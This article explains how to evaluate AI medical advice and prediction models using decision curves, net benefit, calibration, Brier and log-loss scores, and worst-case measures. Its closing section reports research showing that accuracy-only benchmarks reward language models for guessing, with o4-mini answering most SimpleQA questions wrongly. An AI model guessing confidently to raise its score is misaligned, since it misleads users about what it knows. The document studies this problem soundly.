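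Their hypothetical example is a test for bacterial infection in patients with coughs and colds. In one study, of 40 infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic and 60 patients from an orthopaedic clinic, sensitivity and specificity are both 97%. In a second study, in the general population, they are 72% and 92%. At a prevalence of 10%, the proportion of people with a positive result who have an infection would be 78% based on the first study and 50% based on the second. For a doctor who would prescribe antibiotics only at a probability of 60% or more, the test's net benefit would be 56.5 per 1,000 based on the first study and −36 based on the second. Re-weighting the first study for prevalence would not have revealed that the test performs worse in the general population.

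Usher-Smith and colleagues also cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found that accuracy varied with prevalence. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each one-point rise in prevalence. If GPT-5.5's specificity rose at that rate as prevalence fell from 19% to 2%, and its sensitivity didn't change, its net benefit would be between 1.9 and 9.3 per 1,000 instead of 0.1. The re-weighted figures can therefore show that a ranking is fragile, but they aren't reliable enough for choosing a system for a population that nobody has tested it on.

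An evaluator can check existing data for this problem by calculating sensitivity separately for obvious and borderline emergencies. If a system catches nearly all of the obvious emergencies and half of the borderline ones, its overall sensitivity will change whenever the proportion of borderline cases changes.

### Calibration

Good ranking does not protect a system against poor calibration. In this invented example, a system gives each of 1,000 people with abdominal pain one of three probabilities of needing urgent care:

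| Stated probability | People | Needed urgent care | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 100 | 49 | 49% |
| 4% | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 1% | 700 | 21 | 3% |

The system ranks people well, with an AUC of 0.81, but it is overconfident, since its high probabilities are too high and its low ones too low. At a threshold of 5%, it sends only the first group to urgent care, for a net benefit of 46.3 per 1,000, compared with 52.6 for sending everybody. With correct probabilities, it would also send the second group, and the net benefit would be 67.4.

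The system also fails at high thresholds. A threshold of 60% would be strange for urgent care but not for a risky operation. At 60% the system again selects the first group, and its net benefit is −27.5 per 1,000, worse than selecting nobody. Hoessly gives a formula that separates the benefit implied by the scores from the effect of miscalibration:

net benefit = [s/(1 − t)] × [(m − t) + (r − m)],

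where s is the share of people told to act, m is their average stated probability and r is their observed event rate. Here the scores imply a net benefit of 62.5 per 1,000, and miscalibration reduces it by 90.

The simplest check is what Van Calster and colleagues call the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events divided by the number predicted. In the example, the stated probabilities add up to 100 emergencies and 100 occurred, so the ratio is 1 and the check misses the problem. The calibration slope detects it. This is the coefficient from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log odds of the stated probabilities, and a value below 1 means the probabilities are too extreme. In the example it is about 0.5. Van Calster and colleagues nevertheless consider a calibration plot the key tool, because a summary number may hide that a model overestimates risk in one range and underestimates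 it in another.

A miscalibrated model can still be useful. When Van Calster and colleagues tested ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, on 894 women, 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. The model still had a higher net benefit than both defaults at every threshold from 5% to 40%.

Flores and colleagues point out that a decision at a single known threshold requires much less than perfect calibration. The event rate only has to be above the threshold among people told to act and below it among people told not to. Uncertainty about prevalence widens the range over which the probabilities must be right. In the earlier example, a person with a threshold of 10% should act on a score of 10% if prevalence is 19%, but only on a score of 56% if prevalence is 2%. If prevalence could be anywhere between the two, the system needs to be well calibrated for scores from 10% to 56%.

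Calibration can also differ between groups of people. Flores and colleagues tested APACHE IV, a score that predicts deaths in hospital, on public data from intensive care units. Its AUC was noticeably better for African American patients than for white patients. But it was badly miscalibrated for African American patients, and its accuracy was lower for them when the researchers compared the two groups at equal death rates. An evaluator who reported only the AUC would have concluded that the score worked better for African American patients. The researchers caution that the sample is too small to generalise from, since about 10% of patients died and roughly 10% of patients were African American.

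### Recalibration

Recalibration corrects the probabilities without retraining the model. The most common method, which machine learning researchers call Platt scaling, fits two numbers, a and b:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

In the abdominal pain example, this changes the three probabilities from 85%, 4% and 1% to about 52%, 9% and 4%. At a threshold of 5%, the second group goes to urgent care, and the net benefit rises to 67.4. At 60%, the system selects nobody and does no harm. But at 10%, the second group still stays at home, although 15% of its members need urgent care. The method adjusts only two numbers, so it can't correct every error. It also can't fix poor ranking, because it never changes the order of the scores.

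Accuracy is a poor guide to whether recalibration has worked. Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX and compared its performance at a 10% threshold before and after. Its Brier score improved and net benefit did not fall, but accuracy fell markedly. The original model had underestimated risk, so correcting it sent more women for advanced surgery, including some with benign tumours, whose operations count against accuracy as heavily as missed cancers.

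They fitted the correction to the same women they then used to measure performance. This was enough to illustrate how the measures behave, but it would be circular as a test of a system. After logistic recalibration, the observed-to-expected ratio and the slope both equal 1 in the data used for fitting, however poorly calibrated the system is in other data. The correction also fits chance features of the sample, particularly if the sample is small or the method more flexible. Worse, the published curve may describe a corrected system while users receive the uncorrected one.

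*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist for reporting studies of medical prediction models, defines evaluation data as data from people whose data were not used to train, tune or select the model. An evaluator should apply the same rule to recalibration by fitting a and b on one set of people from the target population and drawing the decision curve from another.

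### Sampling error

A curve from a few hundred cases could look different in another sample of the same size. Bootstrapping estimates how different:

1. Draw cases at random from the test set, returning each one before the next draw, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. At every threshold, calculate the net benefit of the system and of each default, and record the differences.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times.
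4. At each threshold, report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Recording the differences matters because the curves rise and fall together from sample to sample. A sample with few emergencies lowers the net benefit of both the system and act-on-all, so their separate intervals can overlap even when one policy almost always has the higher net benefit. If several test items come from one patient, the evaluator should draw whole patients rather than individual items, as Hua and colleagues did for their intervals.

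Re-weighting to a lower prevalence magnifies some of the error. At 2%, each false alarm in the CARE-BENCH rounds represents about 4.5 false alarms per 1,000 people. A rough calculation that treats the rounds as independent gives 95% intervals of −5.6 to 5.7 per 1,000 for GPT-5.5 and 3.9 to 12.7 for Opus 4.7. The true intervals are probably wider, because many rounds share a patient and prevalence may not be exactly 2%.

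### Significance tests and the value of more data

Vickers and colleagues argued in 2023 that significance tests are of questionable value for choosing between policies. A doctor has to either offer a biopsy or not, and waiting for a statistically significant result means keeping the current policy, which may well be worse.

Their example is a hypothetical model for high-grade prostate cancer, tested on 600 men who would all have had a biopsy under current practice. At a threshold of 10%, the model has a net benefit of 167.4 per 1,000, compared with 157.4 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to avoiding nine biopsies per 100 men without missing a cancer. But its 95% interval just includes zero. A study would need four or five times as many men for a reasonable chance of a significant result at 10%, and about 12,000 men at 7.5%. At 5%, even 250,000 would be too few. An evaluator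 who insisted on significance across the range of thresholds would reject a model that most experts would consider useful.

In their view, uncertainty should instead determine whether to collect more data. *Uncertainty and Value of Information in Risk Prediction Modeling* (2021) explains that the policy that looks best may not be the best, so uncertainty carries an expected loss in net benefit. *Value of information* analysis measures this loss. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (2022) applies the analysis to deciding whether to use an existing model in a new population.

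Suppose there is a 70% chance that a system beats the best default by 5 per 1,000 and a 30% chance that it falls short by 5. Adopting it has an expected gain of 2 per 1,000. Someone who knew which case was true would adopt it only in the good case, for an expected gain of 3.5. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.5 per 1,000, equivalent to 150 true positives in a service with 100,000 users. A real study is worth less because it leaves some uncertainty. *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024) gives methods for estimating the gain from a study of a given size, which a funder can compare with the study's cost.

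The rough intervals above imply that perfect information about GPT-5.5 would be worth about 1.1 per 1,000 to someone deciding whether to follow or ignore its advice. For Opus 4.7 the value is close to zero, since its net benefit is almost certainly positive if the prevalence and error rates are right. Vickers and colleagues also suggest a simpler measure, the probability that a system is the best policy. It is easy to estimate from the bootstrap samples, but it doesn't show how much net benefit a wrong choice would lose.

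There is still a good case for publishing intervals. The 2023 argument depends on net benefit including every relevant consequence, but adopting a system may also require new software, training and supervision. A hospital could reasonably refuse to pay for these when the gain might be zero. Kerr and colleagues have argued that policymakers need some measure of uncertainty, most of all when current policy is to intervene on nobody, because a mistaken change would expose people to an intervention they would otherwise have avoided.

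Choosing the highest estimate is also riskier when there are many candidates. The best result among 11 models in one test is probably partly luck, so that model's net benefit will probably be lower in the next test. This applies to MedGemma's net benefit of 10.0 per 1,000 at 2% prevalence. Intervals don't correct for this, but they show how large the effect could be. Evaluators should publish intervals for the difference in net benefit between each system and the better default, so that readers can judge whether more data would be worthwhile. They shouldn't make statistical significance a condition for using a system.

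### What an evaluation report should state

Current guidance differs on confidence intervals. Collins and colleagues ask for them with performance estimates, including those for important subgroups. Van Calster and colleagues, who include Vickers, recommend them for all their measures except clinical utility, citing the recent debate. *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), the version of their guidance published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, still treats a measure of clinical utility as essential.

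TRIPOD+AI has 27 main items and replaces a 2015 checklist. Its items cover the target population, the model's purpose and intended users, the number of people with and without the outcome, and any recalibration. The item on justifying thresholds applies only to studies that develop a model, so a team evaluating another company's system could complete the checklist without explaining its choice of threshold range. The checklist also doesn't explicitly cover the default policies or the counts behind a decision curve.

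Reports on AI advice should fill those gaps:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Action | What the person would do after a positive recommendation, what they would do otherwise, and how the evaluator coded written replies |
| Population | Who was tested, who will use the system, and the prevalence in each group |
| Range | The lowest and highest thresholds, the reason for each, and whether the evaluator chose them before seeing the results |
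| Defaults | Net benefit of act-on-all, act-on-none and current practice, if that is different |
| Counts | True and false positives and negatives at several thresholds, before and after any recalibration |
| Uncertainty | Intervals for the difference from the better default, and results at the lowest and highest plausible prevalence |

Collins and colleagues stress that their checklist covers reporting and does not measure quality. A complete report can still describe a badly designed study. Readers can use *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) to assess a prediction model's quality, risk of bias and applicability.

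If space is short, the counts should take priority over the curve. A reader can use the four counts at a threshold to calculate net benefit, compare it with both defaults and re-weight it for a clinic where emergencies are rarer. A decision curve shows net benefit and the defaults, but a reader can't re-weight it without the counts, because different mixes of true and false positives can give the same net benefit.

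## Whether to reduce the curve to one number

An evaluator may need to rank systems, for instance to choose one for a hospital or to select among hundreds of versions during training. If one system has the highest net benefit at every threshold in the range, it ranks first and no single number is needed. If the curves cross, people with different thresholds are better off with different systems. Reducing each curve to one number then requires a judgement about how much a gain for people at one threshold should count against a loss for people at another.

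Systems A and B, from the first example about abdominal pain, show how much this judgement matters. B is better for people with thresholds below 23%, and A is better for everyone else. With equal weight on each threshold, A has the higher average net benefit from 0% to 100%, but B has the higher average from 5% to 20%.

### Regret and net benefit

Most proposals for a single number average a system's regret, not its net benefit. Written in terms of the cost ratio c, which equals the person's threshold, the regret defined earlier is

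R(c) = c × FP/n + (1 − c) × FN/n.

Every case with the outcome is either a true positive or a false negative, so TP/n equals the prevalence minus FN/n. Putting this into the net benefit formula gives

NB(c) = prevalence − FN/n − [c/(1 − c)] × FP/n = prevalence − R(c)/(1 − c).

Dividing by 1 − c doesn't change which system is better at any one threshold. It matters only when someone adds up results from different thresholds.

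### What the Brier score and log loss average

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if present and 0 if absent. It is also an average of regret over every possible cost ratio. To see why, suppose a system gives someone a probability of s:

- If the outcome is absent, anyone with a cost ratio below s would act needlessly, at a cost of c. Adding up c from 0 to s gives s²/2.
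- If the outcome is present, anyone with a cost ratio above s would fail to act, at a cost of 1 − c. Adding up 1 − c from s to 1 gives (1 − s)²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference, so the average regret over evenly spread cost ratios is half the Brier score. Flores and colleagues, who surveyed the measures used in machine learning papers, trace this result to work from 1966. They state it without the factor of one half, although the last line of their proof of a more general version includes it. The omission doesn't affect how systems rank.

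Log loss is the average of −ln(s) when the outcome is present and −ln(1 − s) when it is absent. The same calculation produces log loss if regret at each cost ratio c has a weight of 1/[c(1 − c)], which is very large near 0% and 100%. This spreads the weight evenly over the log odds of c, so thresholds from 1% to 10% count slightly more than thresholds from 10% to 50%. The Brier score gives the lower range 9% of the weight and the higher range 40%.

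Because of this difference, the Brier score and log loss can rank two models in opposite orders. Hoessly (2026), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, considers an event with a true probability of 10%. One model gives it a probability of 0% and another gives it 25%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, so the first model scores better. But a forecast of 0% leads everyone with a threshold below 10% to the wrong decision, while a forecast of 25% leads those with thresholds between 10% and 25% to the wrong one. The second model has a far better log loss, because a forecast of 0% has an infinite loss whenever the event occurs.

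Other proper scoring rules weight the thresholds differently. Using any of these rules, including the Brier score, involves a value judgment, even if the evaluator doesn't think about values when calculating the score.

When written advice gives no probability, an evaluator can count "go" as 100% and "wait" as 0%. The squared difference is then 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, so the Brier score equals the error rate. It therefore gives the same ranking as accuracy and relies on the same assumptions.

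### The dispute over the Brier score

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) objects to using the score to decide whether doctors should adopt a test or model. In one example, surgeons must decide whether to remove nearby lymph nodes from patients with a cancer that has spread to the nodes in 20% of cases. Removing the nodes does relatively little harm, whereas missing the spread leads to a recurrence, so surgeons should have a low threshold for removing them. The example compares two tests, one with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 50%, and the other with the reverse.

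| Policy | Brier score (lower is better) | Net benefit per 1,000 at t = 5% | At t = 10% | At t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive test | 0.41 | 168.9 | 145.6 | 90.0 |
| Specific test | 0.14 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 90.0 |
| Act-on-all | 0.80 | 157.9 | 111.1 | 0 |
| Act-on-none | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The specific test has a better Brier score than the sensitive test, and so does operating on nobody's lymph nodes. If each yes-or-no result is replaced with the observed rate of disease among patients who got that result, the gap between the tests narrows but their order stays the same. The problem also affects models that give probabilities. A model that overestimated risk had a worse Brier score than one that underestimated it (0.171 against 0.154), but a higher net benefit at a threshold of 5% (158 against 148 per 1,000).

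Assel and colleagues attribute these rankings to prevalence. When few patients have a disease, a test that rarely gives a positive result makes few errors, however serious those errors are. Flores and colleagues describe the same problem in terms of thresholds. The two tests have equal net benefit at 20%, the sensitive test is better below that, and the specific test is better above it. An average that weights all thresholds from 0% to 100% equally therefore puts four fifths of its weight where the specific test is better. Half of its weight falls on thresholds above 50%, where a surgeon would have to consider removing the nodes needlessly worse than missing the cancer's spread.

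The two explanations are compatible, and the disagreement is narrower than it appears. Assel and colleagues say they use Brier scores early in model development. They didn't test versions that weight the two errors differently, and they accept that such a version might work well. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) makes a similar objection to the F score, which combines sensitivity with the positive predictive value. In its cancer example, the usual F score was highest for a more specific test, even though missing a cancer could be fatal.

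### Averaging over a bounded range

Flores and colleagues keep the average but restrict it to a range of cost ratios from a to b. For the Brier score, the calculation has four steps:

1. Raise every stated probability below a to a, and lower every one above b to b.
2. Calculate the Brier score of the adjusted probabilities.
3. Adjust the outcomes in the same way, so that 0 becomes a and 1 becomes b, calculate their Brier score, and subtract it.
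4. Divide by 2(b − a) to get the average regret.

The adjustment loses nothing relevant, since people with thresholds between 5% and 20% would act the same way whether the probability was 40% or 90%. The subtraction removes the error that the adjustment would give even a perfect forecaster. If a system gives a probability of 12% to someone who turns out to have the condition, the average regret over this range is (0.88² − 0.80²)/0.30, or 0.448. People with thresholds between 12% and 20% would have failed to act, and the figure is their regret averaged over the whole range.

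The same adjustment works for log loss, although the paper prints that formula with its sign reversed. Neither bounded score measures whether probabilities outside the range are accurate. A developer who optimised only for thresholds of 5% to 20% could release a system that gives a probability of 90% when it should give 30%, which would mislead anyone who used it for a different decision.

Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues with a Brier score bounded to thresholds of 5% to 20%. The sensitive test now scored better than the specific one (0.12 against 0.18, where lower is better), as surgeons would want. These figures are twice the average regret. The results for models that give probabilities are less convincing. In the new simulation, a well-calibrated model scored slightly worse than a version of it that underestimated risk. This can't happen with a proper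 scoring rule in a sample of a million cases, so the simulation probably contains an error. The results for the two tests are not in doubt, because they follow directly from the tests' sensitivity and specificity.

One ranking in that table still depends on the range. Act-on-all scored 0.20, worse than the specific test, although it has a much higher net benefit at a threshold of 5%. The two policies have the same net benefit at a threshold of 11.6%. Act-on-all would rank ahead if the range ended at 18% instead of 20%. Bounding the range excludes implausible values, but people with thresholds of 5% and 20% still disagree about which policy is better, and the score's ranking matches only one of their preferences.

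### The breast cancer models

The main example in Flores and colleagues' paper is choosing a risk model for preventive tamoxifen at thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, the range discussed earlier. They compared four models on data from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium. Two were logistic regressions, one of which included breast density. The other two used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The researchers modified one of the XGBoost models during training to use an internal decision threshold of 2%.

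| Model | AUC | Log loss, all thresholds | Log loss, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, without density | 0.601 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic, with density | 0.606 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost, modified | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The modified model had the worst log loss over the full range and the best between 1.66% and 3%. The same was true of its Brier score. An evaluator who relied on AUC would have chosen the logistic model with density. Flores and colleagues report that moderate changes to the range did not affect which model was best.

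The comparison leaves out the default policies, but the score for act-on-all is easy to estimate because its regret is c × (1 − prevalence), which is at most c. The scores in the table are totals over the range, not averages, so act-on-all would score at most ln(0.9834/0.97), or 0.0137. Recommending tamoxifen to every woman in the dataset would therefore have been better, at these thresholds, than using any of the three standard models. The models' Brier scores suggest a prevalence of around 3%, which would put act-on-all at about 0.0133. The modified model is better than that by about 8%, compared with 20% for its lead over the other models. A bounded score should therefore always appear next to the scores of both defaults.

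### Choosing the weights

After choosing a range, an evaluator still has to decide how to weight the thresholds within it. Flores and colleagues describe the H-measure, which David Hand proposed in 2009, as any weighted average of regret in which the evaluator sets the weights. This avoids a problem with AUC, which takes its weights from the system's own scores. Hand recommended weights proportional to c(1 − c), where c is the threshold, so the weights are highest at 50%. These weights make comparisons between studies consistent, but they suit few medical decisions. Thresholds below 10% get only 2.8% of the total weight, less than in the Brier score.

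Later researchers have moved the peak to a threshold that an expert chooses. Flores and colleagues object that the expert must also say how widely the weights should spread around the peak, which is hard to do. They prefer even weights between two limits because clinicians can give reasons for a lowest and a highest plausible threshold. This is more practical, but the weights can be even either in the threshold itself, as in the bounded Brier score, or in its log odds, as in the bounded log loss.

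If written advice doesn't change with the threshold, its regret is a straight line in the cost ratio c, so its average regret over a range equals its regret at the average cost ratio. Its average net benefit also equals its net benefit at a single threshold.

| Measure | Range | Single threshold that gives the same ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0% to 100% | 50% |
| Average regret with Hand's weights | 0% to 100% | 50% |
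| Bounded Brier score | 5% to 20% | 12.5% |
| Bounded log loss | 5% to 20% | 11.0% |
| Average net benefit | 5% to 20% | 12.7% |

The differences in the last three rows are small but can matter. In the lymph node example, the specific test and operating on everyone are equally good at 11.6%, so the test does better on the bounded Brier score and operating on everyone does better on the bounded log loss. For most written advice, reporting net benefit at one stated threshold near the middle of the range would be just as informative as an average, and easier to explain.

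### Why averaging net benefit is awkward

Averaging the height of the decision curve gives more weight to differences in regret at high thresholds, although it seems simpler than converting the curve to regret. At a threshold c, the gap in net benefit between two systems is the gap in regret divided by 1 − c. An even average of net benefit therefore gives differences in regret an extra weight of 1/(1 − c), which is 1.05 at a threshold of 5%, 2 at 50% and 10 at 90%.

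The extra weight appears because net benefit gives a true positive the same value at every threshold. Flores and colleagues illustrate the problem with prostate cancer, where patients may agree about the value of survival but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. In Ångström's model, an untreated cancer does every man harm L, and treatment does him harm C whether or not he has cancer, so a true positive is worth L − C. That is 0.9L for a man who considers treatment 10% as bad as an untreated cancer, and 0.6L for a man who considers it 40% as bad. Net benefit counts both as 1. This causes no problem when each man compares systems at his own threshold, but adding the two men's results treats 0.6L and 0.9L as equal.

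Averaging regret fits this case because the cost of an untreated cancer is the same for everyone, but it doesn't fit every case. Millard and colleagues consider two ways of preventing heart disease: lifestyle changes alone, and lifestyle changes combined with statins, which has a higher threshold. Everyone who receives a treatment bears its price and side effects, so these cancel out when the costs of the two kinds of error are added, and the total equals the treatment's benefit to people who would otherwise have become ill. Averaging regret across the two thresholds assumes that this total is the same for both treatments, which would be true only if statins added no benefit.

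A weighted average of net benefit can solve the problem if the evaluator knows enough about the users. With B as the benefit of one needed action, as before, the average benefit per case is

sum over groups of (share of cases × B × net benefit at the group's threshold).

In the earlier example, System X led by 10 per 1,000 at a threshold of 5%, and System Y led by 12 per 1,000 at 40%. If the two groups are the same size, X is better overall when a needed action is worth more than 1.2 times as much to people in the 5% group as to people in the 40% group. The decision curve doesn't include each group's share of the population or the value of a needed action (B) to its members.

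*Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) describes a weighted area under the net benefit curve that Talluri and Shete proposed in 2016 for comparing models whose curves cross. Chi and Birbil use a similar weighted sum to train a points-based risk score with whole-number coefficients. The user chooses the thresholds and weights before training. Training requires a single objective, so the weights must either be chosen by someone or come with a standard loss function. Evaluation doesn't require a single number, so the weighted area is worth reporting only if there is evidence about who the users are.

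### Guarding against the worst case

A system can score well on average even if some users would be better off ignoring it. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which it rains on half of all days. A forecaster always says 0% or 100%, and is right on 80% of rainy days and 80% of dry days. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every day. But someone who would take precautions at a 10% chance of rain gets a net benefit of 389 per 1,000 days by following the forecasts and 444 by taking precautions every day. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that any single bounded proper scoring rule can mislead some users in this way.

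They propose measuring the largest loss instead. For each possible user, they compare the total payoff from trusting the forecasts with the total payoff from always assuming that the event's probability equals its overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall for any user whose payoffs lie between −1 and 1. If it is small relative to the number of forecasts, no such user loses much on average by trusting the forecaster, whatever they use the forecasts for.

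For a yes-or-no decision, U-calibration error compares the forecasts with the better of act-on-all and act-on-none, as a decision curve does. Kleinberg and colleagues show that checking one simple scoring rule for each threshold is enough to find this error to within a factor of two. Each rule equals the Brier loss at its threshold, apart from a term that the forecasts can't affect. An evaluator can therefore look for the threshold where the system's Brier loss exceeds that of the better default by the most.

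Good calibration is enough to keep this error small. The total calibration error is the gap between the predicted and actual number of events, added up over every probability the forecaster used, and the total U-calibration error is at most four times as large. But U-calibration error can also be small when calibration error is large. Suppose a forecaster who always says 50% instead moves each forecast by a different tiny amount in the correct direction. Every probability then occurs only once, so the calibration error becomes very large, although no user is worse off.

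The worst case should also come from a plausible range of thresholds. In the previous section, an overconfident system gave 100 of 1,000 people an 85% chance of needing urgent care when 49 of them needed it. Its largest shortfall in Brier loss is 72 per 1,000, at a threshold of 85%, but nobody would wait for an 85% chance of an emergency before seeking care. Between 5% and 20%, the largest shortfall is 12 per 1,000, at 5%, or 6.3 per 1,000 in net benefit. This smaller shortfall is the relevant one for this decision, and it still means that people with a 5% threshold would do better to seek care without asking the system.

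A more serious limit is that U-calibration sets a low standard. A system that gives everyone the prevalence as their risk has a U-calibration error of zero, yet it helps no one. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) introduced a stricter measure, *Calibration Decision Loss*, which *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) explains as the most that a decision-maker with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose through miscalibration. For the overconfident system at a threshold of 5%, correcting the probabilities would raise net benefit from 46.3 to 67.4 per 1,000, so the loss is 21.1 rather than the 6.3 given by U-calibration's comparison. A system that gives everyone the prevalence would still have a loss of zero, because its probabilities are calibrated.

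Passing a worst-case test also doesn't mean that everyone benefits equally. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) constructs calibrated forecasts that are more useful to some decision-makers than to others. A worst-case test works best for rejecting systems that could harm some users, before other measures rank those that remain.

### Decision calibration

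Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, ask whether users can trust what the probabilities imply about their own decisions. Suppose a hospital has a set of possible loss functions, each of which states how bad every combination of action and outcome is. The predictions are decision-calibrated for that set if the following holds for every loss function and every decision rule that is optimal under one of them:

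expected loss according to the predictions = actual expected loss.

This guarantees that a user can't reduce their loss by switching to a rule designed for someone with different values from the same set. It also guarantees that they can work out their expected loss before the outcomes are known, which matters to a hospital that may never learn what happened to some of its patients. The overconfident system doesn't provide the second guarantee. At a threshold of 5%, its probabilities imply a net benefit of 84.2 per 1,000, but the actual figure is 46.3.

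For a yes-or-no decision, the definition requires that at every threshold in the set, the average stated probability equals the event rate, both among people told to act and among people told not to. If the thresholds run from 5% to 20%, probabilities within that range must be calibrated, but those above and below it only have to be right on average. An evaluator needs far less data to check this than to check full calibration.

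The advantage is greater when there are many possible outcomes, such as a list of diagnoses. Checking that every combination of stated probabilities is right can require exponentially more data as the number of outcomes grows. Zhao and colleagues show that limiting the number of actions makes the task manageable. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the division of cases between actions that produces the largest average errors, then corrects the predictions in each group. They tested it on images of skin lesions with seven diagnoses, using three actions and 500 randomly generated loss functions. It brought expected and actual losses closer together and slightly improved the decisions. Random loss functions are a reasonable way to test the algorithm, but they aren't evidence about patients' values.

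The guarantees apply to averages over a population, so Zhao and colleagues warn that a hospital can't use them to promise an individual patient a low expected loss. The guarantees also don't cover a doctor who combines the prediction with other information, such as the patient's age. As with U-calibration, a system can meet them by giving every patient the correct population average.

### Averages, worst cases and individual choice

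The CARE-BENCH results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 illustrate how the three approaches compare. GPT-5.5 has the higher net benefit at thresholds below 10%, and Opus 4.7 does above 10%. Suppose a health service has to pick one model for patients whose thresholds run from 5% to 20%. Averaging regret evenly over that range gives the same ranking as net benefit at a 12.5% threshold, so it favours Opus 4.7. A cautious buyer might instead compare the most anyone could lose from each choice, which is 3.9 per 1,000 with Opus 4.7 (for people at 5%) and 9.3 per 1,000 with GPT-5.5 (for people at 20%). This method also favours Opus 4.7.

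If patients' thresholds run from 3% to 15% instead, GPT-5.5 is the better choice by both methods. The midpoint is now 9%, and the largest possible loss is 4.4 per 1,000 with GPT-5.5 and 5.4 with Opus 4.7. The range matters more here than the choice between an average and a worst case, so an evaluator with limited time should use it to find out which thresholds patients hold.

The average and the worst-case rule will sometimes favour different systems, and each can be unfair. The average can favour a system that is slightly better for most people and much worse for a few, while under the worst-case rule one unusual threshold can determine the result for everyone. If most patients have thresholds near 15% and a handful have thresholds near 3%, a service that followed the worst-case rule would be choosing a system to suit the handful.

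A service that can offer more than one system, or one system that adjusts to the user, can avoid both problems by letting each person choose. People with thresholds below 10% could use GPT-5.5 and the rest Opus 4.7. Those who are unsure which side of 10% they are on lose little by choosing wrongly, because the systems are almost equally good near that point. But people must have some idea of their threshold, and the survey of doctors on blood clots showed how inconsistent answers about thresholds can be.

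When a leaderboard or a purchasing decision requires one number, average regret over a stated range is usually the best choice. It has a clear meaning, and the same code works for systems that give probabilities and systems that only give advice. The evaluator should also publish the weights, the scores of act-on-all and act-on-none, and each system's largest shortfall within the range against the better of those two policies. The evaluator should include the thresholds where the leading systems' curves cross, so that readers can tell whether the ranking applies to them.

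## Testing whether a model adapts to a stated threshold

One system could suit people with very different thresholds if it changed its behaviour when they told it how bad an error would be. Researchers have mostly studied this with factual questions, which a system can either answer or decline to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". The evaluator states a threshold, t, along with each question and scores the reply as follows:

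| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 |
| Abstention | 0 |
| Wrong answer | −t/(1 − t) |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear to the test-taker how errors and abstentions count (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, April 2026).

If q is the probability that the system's answer is right, the expected score from answering is

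q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t).

Abstaining scores zero, so answering improves the expected score only when q is greater than t. At thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, a wrong answer loses 1, 3 and 9 points. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, misprints the penalty at 75% as 2. With that penalty, answering would improve the expected score at any confidence above 67%.

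The average score is the net benefit of answering, with a correct answer counted as a true positive and a wrong answer as a false positive, so it equals correct/n − w × wrong/n. A system that always abstains follows act-on-none and scores zero. Any other system scores above zero only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is above t, by the rule in the section on calculating net benefit.

The "prevalence" here is the share of questions the system would get right if it answered all of them, so each system has its own. In medical data, by contrast, the prevalence of a disease doesn't depend on which model the doctors use. A system can score well because it knows a lot or because it is good at recognising what it doesn't know. To tell these apart, the evaluator can also ask every question with a threshold of zero and compare the two scores.

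The threshold also means something different here, namely the lowest chance of being right at which a person would want an answer. To test advice about urgent care, the evaluator would have to state the usual net benefit scoring instead. At a 10% threshold, the system would earn 1 point for sending someone to urgent care who needs it, lose 1/9 point for sending someone who doesn't, and score 0 for telling someone to wait. The studies in this section all use questions with a known right answer, so their results may not apply to such advice.

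### Why most benchmarks reward guessing

Accuracy corresponds to a threshold of zero in this scheme. A wrong answer and an abstention both score nothing, so a system should guess even if it has a 1% chance of being right. Some questions will always be unanswerable, so better knowledge can't remove this incentive entirely.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten evaluations from four popular leaderboards in mid-2025, including Humanity's Last Exam (difficult questions from many academic fields) and SWE-bench (software problems). Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even there a guess may score higher. Under its instructions, graders give 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains factual errors.

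Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but this doesn't solve the problem. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model would be perfectly calibrated if it answered every question wrongly with 0% confidence.

Tests of two OpenAI models show how much a score can depend on how readily a model guesses. The researchers tested both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with no scoring rule and then with an instruction that errors carried no penalty.

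| Model and instruction | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

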